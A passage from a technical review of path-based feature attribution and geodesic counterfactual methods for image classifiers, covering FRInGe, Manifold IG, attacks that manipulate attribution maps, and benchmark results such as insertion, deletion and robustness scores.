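Their remedy is to penalise roughness. If L is an operator that measures how much each pixel differs from its neighbours, the full method solves

(G + λI + γ₁LᵀL) v = g + γ₂LᵀLx

The term with γ₁ makes the step smooth, and the term with γ₂ gradually removes fine detail from the image. Both terms come from an assumption about images, not from Fisher geometry, and Martino and Tschiatschek say that other kinds of data would need different terms.

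The cheaper variant, FRInGe-B, uses the rank-1 Fisher metric that merges all classes except the target. Its reference is a target probability of 1/C, or 0.001 for ImageNet, instead of ½. Without smoothing, the step has a closed form. If u is the gradient of the target's log-odds against the rest and p its probability, then

v = k u / (λ + p(1 − p)|u|²)

where the number k depends on p and the next waypoint. The step is parallel to u. Without smoothing, FRInGe-B therefore follows a gradient in the way that the no-cancellation proof wrongly attributes to all geodesics. It can do so because nobody has told it which image to reach.

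In a pilot on 64 images with Inception-v3, FRInGe-B with smoothing took a median of 0.59 seconds per image, against 6.5 seconds for FRInGe and 2.5 for IG with 300 steps. The pilot used a coarse setting of about nine steps per image. FRInGe-B's completeness error was 48 per cent, compared with 5.5 per cent for FRInGe and 1 per cent for IG, so it gained some of its speed by sacrificing accuracy. FRInGe-B also has no control over the other 999 classes, so it may stop at an image that the classifier confidently assigns to one of them. The scores then contrast the target with that class instead of with "no information".

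### The benchmark on six networks

Martino and Tschiatschek compared their methods with ten others on about 1,000 ImageNet images and six networks, explaining the top class each time. Two of the evaluation measures depend only on the ranking of the pixels. Insertion starts with a blurred image, restores pixels from the highest score down, and records how quickly the class probability recovers. Deletion blurs pixels in the same order and records how quickly it falls. Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS) modifies both by penalising scores whose size does not match the change in probability. Averaged over the six networks, the results for the most relevant methods are:

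| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | MAS insertion (higher is better) | MAS deletion (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FRInGe | 0.601 | 0.191 | 0.661 | 0.335 |
| FRInGe-B | 0.627 | 0.154 | 0.637 | 0.328 |
| BlurIG | 0.651 | 0.145 | 0.643 | 0.325 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.600 | 0.165 | 0.576 | 0.336 |
| Geodesic IG | 0.562 | 0.176 | 0.544 | 0.398 |
| Guided IG | 0.559 | 0.206 | 0.575 | 0.373 |
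| Manifold IG | 0.527 | 0.255 | 0.552 | 0.405 |
| IG | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.546 | 0.411 |

FRInGe's clearest success is on MAS insertion, where it beat all ten existing methods on five of the six networks and was slightly behind BlurIG on the sixth, VGG-19. Martino and Tschiatschek tuned FRInGe separately for each network on some of the images used in the comparison, which gives it an advantage of unknown size. The advantage is probably smaller on MAS than on insertion and deletion, because they did not tune for MAS.

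BlurIG had the best insertion and deletion scores of the ten existing methods on every network, and it also beat FRInGe on both measures. Its path starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and sharpens it step by step, independently of the classifier. Martino and Tschiatschek note that a method that removes detail by blurring may have an advantage in a test that does the same. FRInGe-B came close to BlurIG on the four ResNets, with slightly lower deletion scores on all of them, but fell behind on the other two networks.

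The benchmark tests Geodesic IG independently and on many more images than the original test did. Geodesic IG beat IG on insertion and deletion on all six networks, with deletion scores of 0.135 against 0.178 on ResNet-18 and 0.229 against 0.324 on ResNet-152. This supports the claim that its path ranks pixels better than the straight line does. It also had lower deletion scores than FRInGe on every network except ResNet-18. But SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input and uses no baseline, path or metric, beat Geodesic IG on both measures on all six networks.

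Infidelity, which measures the error in using the scores to predict how small random noise will change the target logit, was below 0.5 for most methods and between 3,810 and 6,290 for Geodesic IG. The paper does not explain this, but the figures imply that Geodesic IG's scores are very large. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 in every coordinate, so it contributes 0.0004|A|² to the infidelity, where |A| is the square root of the sum of the squared scores. For the infidelity to reach 3,810, |A| has to be about 3,100.

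If no positive and negative scores cancelled, that number could not exceed the change in the output, which is unlikely to be more than a few dozen for a single logit. So either huge positive and negative scores offset each other, as they might on a jagged path, or the scores do not add up to the right total, which the wrong displacement in the printed formula could cause. Either way, this implementation lacked the property that Salek and Enguehard's theorem guarantees.

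Manifold IG, which takes its path from a model of the data, did about as well as IG on insertion and worse on deletion on every network. This is weak evidence about the published method because the benchmark used an altered version, with a ready-made VAE, 12 points per path, and an average of gradients instead of the integral along each segment.

### How much the Fisher metric contributes

Martino and Tschiatschek also ran FRInGe with parts removed. One version follows the waypoints by moving straight along g, without the metric. Another uses the damped Fisher step but no smoothing. A third keeps only the term that removes detail from the image. These are averages over the six networks:

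| Version | Insertion | MAS insertion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Straight along g, no smoothing | 0.462 | 0.530 |
| Fisher step, no smoothing | 0.449 | 0.518 |
| Fisher step, only the detail-removing term | 0.558 | 0.570 |
| Full FRInGe | 0.601 | 0.661 |

Without smoothing, the Fisher step did slightly worse than the plain step on insertion, deletion and both MAS scores on all six networks. Both steps also did worse than ordinary IG on insertion and deletion on every network. Most of FRInGe's advantage therefore appears only with smoothing. This is consistent with the idea that an unsmoothed path changes the prediction through faint patterns, which would also explain why BlurIG does so well without any metric.

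Smoothing may still need the Fisher metric to work. Comparing the full method with a plain step that uses both smoothing terms would settle this, if the plain step were tuned as carefully and run on the whole set of images. Martino and Tschiatschek tried a plain step with the detail-removing term on a single image. The term made the intermediate images change in a more organised way, but the attribution was still speckled.

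## Feature attribution along paths set by the data

FRInGe's smoothing terms are based on the assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. A generator trained on photographs captures much more about how images look, so a path through images it can produce avoids many of the strange inputs that a straight line passes through. These inputs are worth avoiding because training rewards a classifier only for its outputs on the training data. At other inputs, and even at a training image in directions that lead away from the data, the classifier's gradients depend largely on the architecture, the initial weights and chance, and someone can also set them on purpose.

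### Changing the map but not the prediction

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, attacked explanations by changing the image. They took an image x and the attribution map m of an unrelated image, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

|h(x′) − m|² + c |g(x′) − g(x)|²

where h is the explanation method, g the network's output, and c sets the balance. The search needs second derivatives, which are zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network. They therefore ran it on a copy with softplus units, a smooth version of ReLU, and tested the result on the original network.

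An attack on VGG16, tested with ImageNet images, could give a photograph of a dog the attribution map of a cat while the photograph looked almost the same. The predicted class never changed in 100 runs per method, and the median change in the output was around 0.001. The attack worked on all six explanation methods tested, including integrated gradients (IG).

They traced the problem to curvature. Inputs with the same score form a surface, and the gradient is perpendicular to it. If a short move along the surface turns the gradient sharply, the surface must bend sharply too. For example, f(x, y) = y + 0.01 sin(500x) is zero at both (0, 0) and (π/500, 0), which are only 0.0063 apart. But the gradient is (5, 1) at the first point and (−5, 1) at the second, so a gradient map would show x as the most important feature both times, with opposite signs. (IG would average out this particular ripple.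 With the origin as baseline, its score for x never exceeds 0.01 in size.)

Their theorem limits how much the gradient's direction can change between two inputs on such a surface. The limit is the largest nearby curvature times the length of the shortest curve on the surface between the inputs. In the example, the largest curvature is 2,500 and the curve is 0.0214 long, so the limit is about 53. The actual change is 1.96, and two vectors of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. The theorem therefore explains why lower curvature helps, but it guarantees something about a particular image only when the limit is below 2.

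For a softplus network, the curvature is at most proportional to β, the number that sets how sharply each unit bends. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore compute the explanation on a copy of the network that uses softplus units with β of about 1. Doing so recovered the original maps from attacked images, and attacks aimed directly at the smoothed method were less successful. The method takes one forward and one backward pass, compared with 10 to 50 of each for SmoothGrad. However, the map describes the copy, whose predictions can differ from the original network's. For example, at an input of 0, a softplus unit with β = 1 outputs 0.69, whereas a ReLU unit outputs 0.

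### Two classifiers that agree on the data

Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, changed the classifier rather than the images. In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants by 0.9 × gender + 0.1 × income, with gender coded as 1 for men and −1 for women. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes, which always equal 0.4 × income. Because 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every real applicant, adding 1,000 times this quantity to the score changes no decision. The weights become 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for taxes, and the gradient now makes gender look almost irrelevant.

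The same trick works on a curved data manifold. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier, another exists that gives the same outputs on the data but has any chosen gradient values in the directions perpendicular to the manifold. If the manifold has far fewer dimensions than the input space, nearly all directions are perpendicular to it, so choosing these values is enough to control most of the attribution map.

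They then trained networks on MNIST, FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 to keep their predictions but show the number 42 in their attribution maps. Structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, was around 0.8 between these maps and the target, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. A single manipulated network produced misleading maps with the gradient, gradient times input and IG.

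To fix this, Anders and colleagues project the gradient onto the tangent space of the data manifold, which contains the directions in which a small step stays on the manifold. This removes the part of the gradient that the manipulation controls. In the loan example, the projected gradient is then (0.9, 0.086, 0.034) for both versions of the classifier. For images, the tangent space has to be estimated first. Anders and colleagues used each image's nearest neighbours for MNIST and FashionMNIST. They trained an autoencoder for CIFAR-10 because its training images were too sparse for that method, and the computation took about 48 hours on four GPUs.

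The loan example shows that a path through realistic inputs does not give the same protection. The straight line from a baseline of (0, 0, 0) to a man with income 1 and taxes 0.4 obeys the tax rule at every point, yet IG on the manipulated classifier gives 0.9 to gender, 400.1 to income and −400 to taxes. Any other path between these points that obeys the rule gives the same scores.

This happens because a feature's score uses the partial derivative for that feature alone, and changing income without changing taxes moves the input off the data manifold. Only the sum of the scores depends purely on movement along the manifold. Projecting the gradients onto the manifold's tangent space before integrating them would solve the problem, giving scores of 0.9, 0.086 and 0.014. These would still add up to the change in output, because the path never moves perpendicular to the manifold.

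Zaher and colleagues recount that later attacks also manipulated explanations from methods that use no gradients, as well as global explanations of a model's overall behaviour. Most defences changed how classifiers are trained, either by including adversarial examples or by rewarding attribution maps that stay similar when the input changes slightly. Zaher and colleagues instead changed the path along which attributions are computed.

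### Manifold IG

Their method, Manifold IG, works as follows:

1. Train a VAE on the photographs. Zaher and colleagues added plain black and white images to the training data so that the VAE could reproduce the usual baselines.
2. Pass all the photographs through the VAE and train the classifier on the reconstructions, with the original labels.
3. Encode the baseline and the image to be explained, and find the geodesic between their latent codes under the decoder's pullback metric.
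4. Decode the points on the geodesic into images.
5. Integrate the classifier's gradients along these images.

The scores follow from the general path formula with γ(t) = g(z(t)), where z(t) is the latent geodesic and g is the decoder. The path ends at the VAE's reconstruction of the photograph, so completeness holds for the reconstruction.

A generator with one latent coordinate shows how the data determine the path. Suppose g(z) = (z, z²), so that realistic inputs lie on a parabola, and the classifier is f(x, y) = xy. Between (0, 0) and (1, 1), the attribution score is ∫ z² dz = ⅓ for x and ∫ z · 2z dz = ⅔ for y. IG gives each ½. With the generator g(z) = (z, z³), the scores would be ¼ and ¾ for the same classifier and inputs.

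Zaher and colleagues tested the method on the Oxford-IIIT Pet dataset, which has 37 categories of pets, and the Oxford 102 Flower dataset. They used three pretrained classifiers, VGG16, ResNet-18 and InceptionV1. They retrained only the final part of each for 10 epochs (passes through the data), then adjusted all the weights for another 7. Each image had 110,592 coordinates and its latent code had 9,216. To find the geodesics, they minimised energy in up to 300 rounds, using the decoder's derivatives. Shao and colleagues had used the encoder's Jacobian instead to save time, but Zaher and colleagues considered that less faithful.

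In one example from Zaher and colleagues, the classifier's output for a dog rose quickly near the black end of the straight line and then stayed almost flat. Along the geodesic it rose more gradually, and the area around the nose appeared first. They see the flat stretch as a source of noise in IG because gradients there contribute little information. They also claim that the whole geodesic stays on the data manifold. This is doubtful near the start, since no photographs lie between a black square and a dog. The VAE's training data included black images only because Zaher and colleagues added them, and the VAE had to generate the images in between without any examples to learn from.

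### How well the method resisted the attack

For the robustness test, Zaher and colleagues used the attack of Dombrowski and colleagues to make IG's map of one image resemble that of another. They then measured the structural similarity between each method's maps before and after the attack:

| Data | Classifier | IG | Smooth IG | Manifold IG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pets | VGG16 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
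| Pets | ResNet-18 | 0.48 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Pets | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | VGG16 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Flowers | ResNet-18 | 0.41 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Flowers | InceptionV1 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

Smooth IG is IG with SmoothGrad's averaging. Manifold IG's maps changed the least in all six cases, but the attack was designed against IG's straight line. The results show that an attack on IG transfers poorly to Manifold IG, which is useful if the attacker does not know which method the user will choose. They are little evidence of how Manifold IG would fare against an attacker who does know. Dombrowski et al. and Anders et al. both attacked their own remedies directly, while Zaher et al. acknowledge that new attacks could target theirs.

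The VAE may also account for much of the result. Zaher and colleagues point out that it can remove noise, including adversarial noise. If the encoder gives the attacked image nearly the same code as the original, every path between latent codes will produce nearly the same map for both. A simple control would be to pass the attacked image through the VAE and then apply ordinary IG.

Manifold IG also scored best on two other measures, for which lower values are better. Maximum sensitivity is the largest change in the map when the image changes slightly. On the pets it was 0.17 for Manifold IG, 0.42 for Smooth IG and 0.87 for IG. Infidelity, in the same order, was 1.86, 4.30 and 7.65 on the pets, and 3.46, 9.81 and 15.26 on the flowers.

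None of these numerical comparisons includes a straight line in the VAE's latent space, so they don't show that the geodesic itself helps. Zaher and colleagues do compare the two in pictures, and for one of the images the maps look alike, which they attribute to low curvature along the path. This may be common, since the latent geodesics of Shao and colleagues were close to straight. If so, much of the benefit could come from the VAE and the retrained classifier, and a user could skip the geodesic search. The altered version in the 2026 benchmark had no clear advantage over IG.

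### Paths through neighbours and through noise

A path can follow the data without a generator. In *Enhanced Integrated Gradients*, Jha, Aicher and colleagues (2020) proposed going from the baseline to the input through nearest neighbours among real examples. They also tried a neighbour path and a straight line in an autoencoder's latent space. All three are called Enhanced IG, so comparisons can mislead. Zaher and colleagues tested the straight latent line, whereas Salek and Enguehard tested a graph of neighbours. Every stop on a neighbour path can be a real example, but the points between stops are still blends, and in a sparse dataset the nearest neighbour may be far away.

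The main application was a network that predicts RNA splicing, the process in which a cell cuts the RNA copy of a gene and joins some of the pieces, keeping different ones in different tissues. Jha and colleagues combined the network's 1,357 input features into 781 groups. With an all-zero baseline, IG found no groups that were significant for splicing in the brain. It found 488 with the neighbour path, 85 with the straight latent line and 24 with the latent neighbour path.

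However, an all-zero baseline includes pieces of RNA with length zero, which makes no biological sense. With baselines taken from the median of pieces that all tissues keep, the ordinary straight line found 621 groups, and the other paths found similar numbers. The baseline therefore mattered more than the path here. Jha and colleagues caution that finding more features is not necessarily better, and 70 to 100 groups were enough for the best predictions.

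The method also pointed to the protein A1CF as a regulator of splicing in the liver. Data from mice without the gene for A1CF supported this, as did measurements of where the protein binds. Few attribution methods have had such an independent check. The check does not show which path is best, though, because the analysis used all four paths with two kinds of baseline. A later cancer study, *Identifying common transcriptome signatures of cancer by interpreting deep learning models*, took its baseline from healthy tissue and used a straight path in the original feature space.

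*Denoising Diffusion Path* (Lei and others, 2024) uses a diffusion model to build a path of straight segments through noisy images centred on the image to be explained, with less noise at each stage. Lei and others report clearer maps and better scores than earlier path methods, and the path can be combined with IG. A diffusion model can produce more realistic images than a VAE, and using it only to build the path does not in principle require retraining the classifier. But very noisy early images would also differ from the training data of a classifier trained on clean photographs.

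Some methods produce cleaner maps without a model of the data. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, use singular value decomposition to break the difference between baseline and input into simple patterns, and add the largest patterns first. They too report less noise and better scores. BlurIG's results in the 2026 benchmark also suggest that introducing coarse structure before fine detail may be enough. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attributions in Path Methods*, instead search for a path that concentrates high scores on a few indispensable features. This makes a map easier to read, but a classifier may rely slightly on many features.

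### Do gradients along the data explain more?

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested the idea behind these methods more directly. They measured how much of an attribution lies along the data manifold by dividing the length of its projection onto the tangent space by its total length. For one dataset, they trained a classifier on 1,024-pixel images of digits generated by a VAE with 10 latent coordinates, so they could calculate the tangent space exactly.

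A random map would have an alignment score of about √(10/1024) ≈ 0.10. The plain gradient averaged 0.31, and gradient times input averaged 0.40. For a network trained on adversarial examples, the plain gradient reached 0.68. In an ordinary network, alignment improved early in training and then declined as the network fitted the labels more closely.

They also showed pairs of maps to people who had been told nothing about explanations. Participants judged the tangential part of a map more structured than the perpendicular part in 580 of 600 comparisons, and never the reverse. On CIFAR-10, they favoured gradient times input over the gradient for highlighting the object in 217 of 300 answers, and favoured the gradient in 36. When they compared two complete maps of the same digit, they preferred the one with the larger tangential share by 315 to 143, although the average shares were only 0.38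 and 0.32.

This is good evidence that people find such maps clearer, but not that the maps describe the classifier better. Bordt and colleagues note that a random map in the tangent space also looks structured, though it is unrelated to the classifier. They therefore call alignment a necessary but not sufficient condition.

Another of their results shows that an evaluation can easily fail to detect the difference. The remove-and-retrain test deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how well a newly trained classifier performs without them. On the digits, a ranking computed from the tangent space alone scored better than every attribution method, even though it contained no information about the classifier. A good score on this test can therefore come entirely from the data.

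Whether an attribution needs to align with the data manifold depends on the purpose of the explanation. Bordt and colleagues hold that an attribution unrelated to the data is not an explanation, even if it is highly relevant to the model. They also prove that a classifier with no test errors can have gradients perpendicular to the manifold on almost half of its inputs. Small changes that stay within the data have almost no effect on the prediction in the direction of such a gradient, so someone who only wants to know how the classifier handles ordinary photographs can reasonably ignore it. But the gradient also shows how a small artificial change could alter the prediction, which may matter most to someone worried about attacks.

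Later work suggests changing the classifier so that the two aims conflict less. According to Zaher and colleagues, Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju argued in 2023 that gradients match human perception when a model is more robust off the manifold than on it. The part of the gradient perpendicular to the manifold is then small, so projecting it out or keeping the path realistic hides less of the model's behavior.

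### What a realistic path can hide

A generator can also remove features of the real data. Suppose most of the cat photographs in a training set come from one camera whose sensor leaves a faint grain, and a classifier learns to use the grain. A VAE that smooths away fine detail will leave the grain out of its reconstructions. A classifier retrained on those reconstructions cannot learn to use it, and the images along the path given to the original classifier don't contain it either. The heatmap might then highlight the ears and whiskers, and the user could not tell that the original classifier had relied on the grain.

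Retraining is therefore the most serious objection to using Manifold IG to explain an existing classifier. Its maps may describe the retrained classifier well, but that is a different model. Zaher and colleagues say their approach does not reduce accuracy, but give no accuracy figures. Even equal accuracy would not show that the maps also explain the original classifier, because two classifiers can agree on all the data and still have very different gradients, as in the loan example. *Data geometry preserves prediction but reshapes explanation* (2026) also warns that explanations obtained under different metrics may not be interchangeable even when predictive performance is similar, and recommends reporting the geometry used along with the model.

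IG's straight-line path shows how the output builds up as every pixel moves in proportion from the baseline, including the classifier's response to blended images it would never receive in use. A path set by the classifier's own sensitivities shows which features account for a change in its prediction along that path, which may pass through adversarial images. Manifold IG and related methods are better suited to showing which features account for the change in output as one plausible image turns into another. Their attributions depend on the generator as well as the classifier, so it is worth repeating the analysis with a second generator before relying on the map.

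If the classifier can't be changed, one can follow the decoded path to the reconstruction and then add a straight segment from there to the original photograph. The scores on this last segment add up to the difference between the classifier's outputs for the two images. For example, if the output is 6 for the reconstruction and 9 for the photograph, the path through the generator leaves 3 units unexplained, and the heatmap of the last segment shows which pixels account for them. Large positive and negative scores on that segment would be a warning even if the two outputs were equal, because the classifier could be responding to details that the generator removed and whose effects cancel.

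## Counterfactual images along geodesics

A counterfactual image shows what the pixels would have to look like for a prediction to change, while a heatmap only marks the pixels that contributed to the prediction. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) developed a method for finding counterfactuals to explain automated decisions to people without requiring them to understand the algorithm. In one of their examples, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000, and the explanation is that £45,000 would have been enough.

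### Wachter's objective and its distance

In the original form of the objective, Wachter and colleagues use a squared loss and adjust the balance λ during the search:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where x′ is the new input, y′ the desired output and d a distance. In practice they solve for x′ with a fixed λ, increase λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′. They start several runs from random values and keep the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

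As a first choice of distance, they suggest the sum of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k over all features k. MAD_k is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance between feature k and its median. If it is £10,000 for income and 10 years for age, then £15,000 more income and 15 more years of age each add 1.5 to the distance. Adding absolute values instead of squares favours changing only a few features. This distance suits tables better than images. The corner pixel of an MNIST digit is black in nearly every image, so its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

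For images, the choice of distance can determine whether the search returns an explanation or an adversarial example. Suppose either of two changes would make a classifier label a 224 by 224 colour photograph of a cat as a dog. The first moves each of the 150,528 coordinates up or down by 1/255 in a faint pattern. The second gives the cat a dog's ears by changing 1,000 coordinates by 0.5 each. The faint pattern has a Euclidean distance of 1.52 from the original, compared with 15.8 for the ears, so a search that minimises Euclidean distance returns the pattern. A search that minimises the sum of absolute differences returns the ears instead, because their sum is 500 and the pattern's is 590.

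### Can any distance tell them apart?

Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name". They argued that it explains little because most attacks use distances that favour tiny changes to many variables, and because the resulting images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images and so do not represent a possible world. They concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could describe that space better.

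In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) reject both reasons. Against the first, they cite Su and others, who found that changing a single pixel is enough in most cases to make a network choose a wrong class. In the example above, turning one pixel from black to white gives a sum of absolute differences of 3, compared with 500 for the ears. Against the second, they point out that adversarial images still fool a network when printed and photographed with a cheap camera, so they can occur in the world.

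Browne and Swift argue that the difference is what the changed variables mean to a person. The algorithm processes both income and the redness of a pixel as numbers, but income means something to a loan applicant, while the redness of one pixel means nothing to a viewer. They would accept a counterfactual about a hidden unit that reliably responds to hubcaps, for example that a stronger response would have changed the label from "building" to "car". But they doubt that researchers can find such units consistently.

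Zaher and colleagues accept the objection to possible worlds, because a generator can produce adversarial examples that lie on the data manifold. They still maintain that a robust network's metric can separate these examples from counterfactuals if the search is suitably guided.

Mathematically, a distance that separates them always exists. For example, it can be 0 for identical images, 1 for pairs whose difference people consider meaningful, and 2 for all other pairs. This satisfies the triangle inequality because any detour through a third image has length at least 2. But whoever builds this distance must already know the human judgements, which supports Browne and Swift. The claim of Zaher and colleagues is more interesting because it implies that a robust network can approximate those judgements without anyone collecting them, although testing the claim requires human judges.

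### Gradient steps under a metric

Pegios and colleagues use a metric to shape each step of the search. They work in the latent space of a VAE and start at the code of the original input. If ∇ℓ is the gradient of the classification loss at the current code z, the update is

r = G⁻¹∇ℓ,  z ← z − η r/|r|

Among all small steps of equal length under G, a step in this direction lowers the loss most. For example, let G = diag(100, 1), so that changing the first coordinate gives a step ten times as long under G as changing the second by the same amount, and let the gradient be (1, 1). Ordinary gradient descent changes both coordinates equally. The Riemannian step has r = (0.01, 1), so it changes almost only the second coordinate. If both steps have a Euclidean length of 0.1, the ordinary one lowers the loss by about 0.141 and has length 0.711 under G. The Riemannian one lowers the loss by about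 0.101 and has length of about 0.1005 under G, so it lowers the loss about five times as much per unit of that length.

Dividing by |r| cancels the metric's overall scale, so the update would be the same if G were the identity or 10,000 times the identity. The metric therefore affects the route only where its scale varies with direction, as at the edge of the data. There the VAE's variance term is large in directions where the decoder's uncertainty increases, and G⁻¹ shrinks those components of the step. To make the variance grow away from the training data, Pegios and colleagues compute it with a radial basis function network, whose output depends on the distance to a set of centres.

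The first version, RSGD, uses the decoder's metric alone. The second, RSGD-C, combines the decoder with the metric of the classifier's last hidden layer. The classifier's output depends on that layer, h, only through a weighted sum wᵀh. If J is the Jacobian from latent codes to h and the variance term is ignored, the gradient is a multiple of Jᵀw and the step is a multiple of (JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀw, which is the least-squares solution r of Jr = w. An RSGD-C step therefore moves the hidden representation as nearly as possible at right angles to the classifier's boundary, given what the decoder can produce.

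Pegios and colleagues tested both versions on two tables. Adult has about 49,000 census records with 13 features, and the classifier predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. Give Me Some Credit has about 116,000 records with 10 features and concerns financial distress. The VAEs had five latent coordinates. The comparison method, SGD, takes ordinary gradient steps in the same latent space. After 100 steps without any penalty for leaving the original, the averages were:

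| Data | Method | Distance to nearest training record | Distance to original | Confidence in new label | Share that reached it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | SGD | 0.33 | 2.58 | 0.94 | 99% |
| Adult | RSGD | 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 96% |
| Adult | RSGD-C | 0.07 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 95% |
| Credit | SGD | 0.026 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 100% |
| Credit | RSGD | 0.021 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 92% |
| Credit | RSGD-C | 0.020 | 0.49 | 0.79 | 90% |

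The metric helped a lot on Adult and only slightly on the credit data. Adding a penalty for leaving the original improved SGD on Adult to 0.13 and 0.98, still worse than RSGD without a penalty. But after a fixed number of steps, a method that takes smaller steps will end up closer to the original and at lower confidence. Comparing methods at equal confidence is fairer, and Pegios and colleagues report that on Adult their methods still stayed closer to the data and to the original. On the credit data, RSGD-C had to move further from the original than RSGD to reach the same confidence.

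The metric also does not account for which features a person can change. In the credit data, Pegios and colleagues treated only age as unchangeable, yet all three methods changed it in at least 96 per cent of cases. Some of these changes may be very small, but the explanations would need correcting before an applicant received them.

Neither version computes a geodesic, because each step depends only on the metric and the gradient at the current point. In the strip example from the beginning, suppose the loss falls steadily with x and the target class begins at x = 1. Inside the strip the metric is a multiple of the identity, so it doesn't change the search direction, and the search goes straight through with a total length of 2.8. The shortest route to the target class goes around the strip and has length 1.24, but finding it requires comparing whole curves.

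### Ordinary steps in a generator's coordinates

In *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models*, Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues (2022) take ordinary gradient steps in the latent coordinates of a generator until the classifier assigns the target class with high confidence. They use no explicit metric. A map is diffeomorphic if it is smooth and has a smooth inverse. A normalizing flow, an invertible network with as many latent coordinates as pixels, satisfies this exactly, while other generators satisfy it only approximately.

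Taking a gradient step in a generator's latent space can keep the image near the data. If J is the generator's Jacobian and g the gradient with respect to the pixels, the latent gradient is Jᵀg, so a small gradient descent step in latent space moves the image along −JJᵀg. Suppose the data form a thin band in the plane and the generator is a flow that maps (z₁, z₂) to (z₁, 0.01z₂). With g = (1, 1), the point moves along −(1, 0.0001), almost exactly along the band, because the flow scales the direction across the band by 0.01 and JJᵀ applies that factor twice. This is consistent with *Diffeomorphic Explanations with Normalizing Flows* (Dombrowski, Gerken and Kessel, 2021), which established a theoretical connection between gradient ascent on the data manifold and gradient ascent in the flow's latent space.

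A Riemannian step would undo the benefit here. With the pullback metric JᵀJ, the image moves along −J(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg. For a flow, J is square and invertible, so this reduces to −g, the pixel gradient direction that attackers use. For a generator with fewer latent coordinates than pixels, it is the projection of −g onto the directions in which the generator can change the image. This metric therefore does not discourage adversarial changes within the generator's range. RSGD needs the variance term for that, which only discourages codes where the decoder is uncertain.

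Flows have a different weakness, which is that they continuously deform their latent space and so cannot tear a hole in it. They can only stretch a region until few points fall there. Pegios and colleagues trained a flow on points from a surface with a hole. The flow represented the hole poorly, and the search went straight through it, whereas RSGD and RSGD-C on a VAE penalized paths through the hole.

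### Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics

Zaher and colleagues presented Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics (PCG) at the ICLR conference in 2026. PCG optimises a whole curve in the latent space of a StyleGAN generator. It measures the curve with the metric from the robust ResNet-50. The procedure is:

1. Encode the input and an arbitrary real image of the target class, and join the two codes by a straight line of ten steps.
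2. In phase 1, keep both ends fixed and lower the energy of the curve for 200 rounds.
3. In phase 2, release the far end. For 300 rounds, lower the energy plus λ times the classification loss of the image at the far end. Start with λ = 0.0001 and multiply it by five every 50 rounds.
4. Every 50 rounds of phase 2, look for waypoints that already have the target label. Make the one nearest to the input the new far end, and insert midpoints to restore the number of waypoints.

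Phase 2 minimises a version of Wachter's objective that uses geodesic distance instead of pixel distance. If the far end is at geodesic distance D from the input, the lowest-energy curve between them has energy ½D². Minimising over the waypoints and the far end therefore amounts to minimising ½D² + λℓ over the far end alone.

The two terms oppose each other. Suppose the decision boundary is at D = 3 and the loss is log(1 + exp(3 − D)). At the boundary, moving the far end outward raises the energy at a rate of 3 and lowers the weighted loss at a rate of λ/2, so the minimum lies in the target class only if λ is greater than 6. With a smaller λ, the far end would eventually return to the original class. In practice, PCG stops after a fixed number of rounds, and the re-anchoring in the fourth step shortens the curve while keeping the label.

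Experiments with λ show the same conflict. With λ fixed at 0.0001, only 37 per cent of the far ends kept the target label. With λ fixed at 4, 87 per cent kept it, but the average LPIPS distance from the original was 0.51. With the schedule that increases λ, 95 per cent kept the label, and the distance was 0.21. Starting that schedule at 0.01 instead of 0.0001 raised the share to 97 per cent but also raised the distance to 0.51, so the distance depends heavily on the starting value.

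### Results on animals, faces and leaves

Zaher and colleagues used three image datasets: AFHQ (cats, dogs and wild animals), FFHQ (70,000 faces) and PlantVillage (healthy and diseased leaves). They generated images with StyleGAN2 and repeated the work on animals and faces with StyleGAN3. Training a StyleGAN2 from scratch took about 140 hours on an H100 GPU. The classifiers to be explained were ordinary two-class VGG-19 networks. FFHQ has no labels, so they trained the face classifiers on CelebA.

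They compared PCG with RSGD, RSGD-C and two methods that take ordinary latent steps. REVISE, which Joshi and others proposed in 2019, penalises distance from the original in pixels. VSGD is the method of Dombrowski and colleagues without any distance term. All five had the same generator, the same encoder and 500 rounds. On AFHQ with StyleGAN2, the averages were:

| Method | Pixel distance (L2) | Standard-feature distance | Robust-feature distance | R-FID | Share with target label |
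| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| REVISE | 0.73 | 1.08 | 2.70 | 50.1 | 98% |
| VSGD | 1.49 | 1.60 | 2.90 | 46.7 | 92% |
| RSGD | 1.32 | 0.70 | 1.85 | 37.8 | 96% |
| RSGD-C | 1.45 | 0.65 | 1.75 | 28.3 | 94% |
| PCG | 1.14 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 9.1 | 95% |

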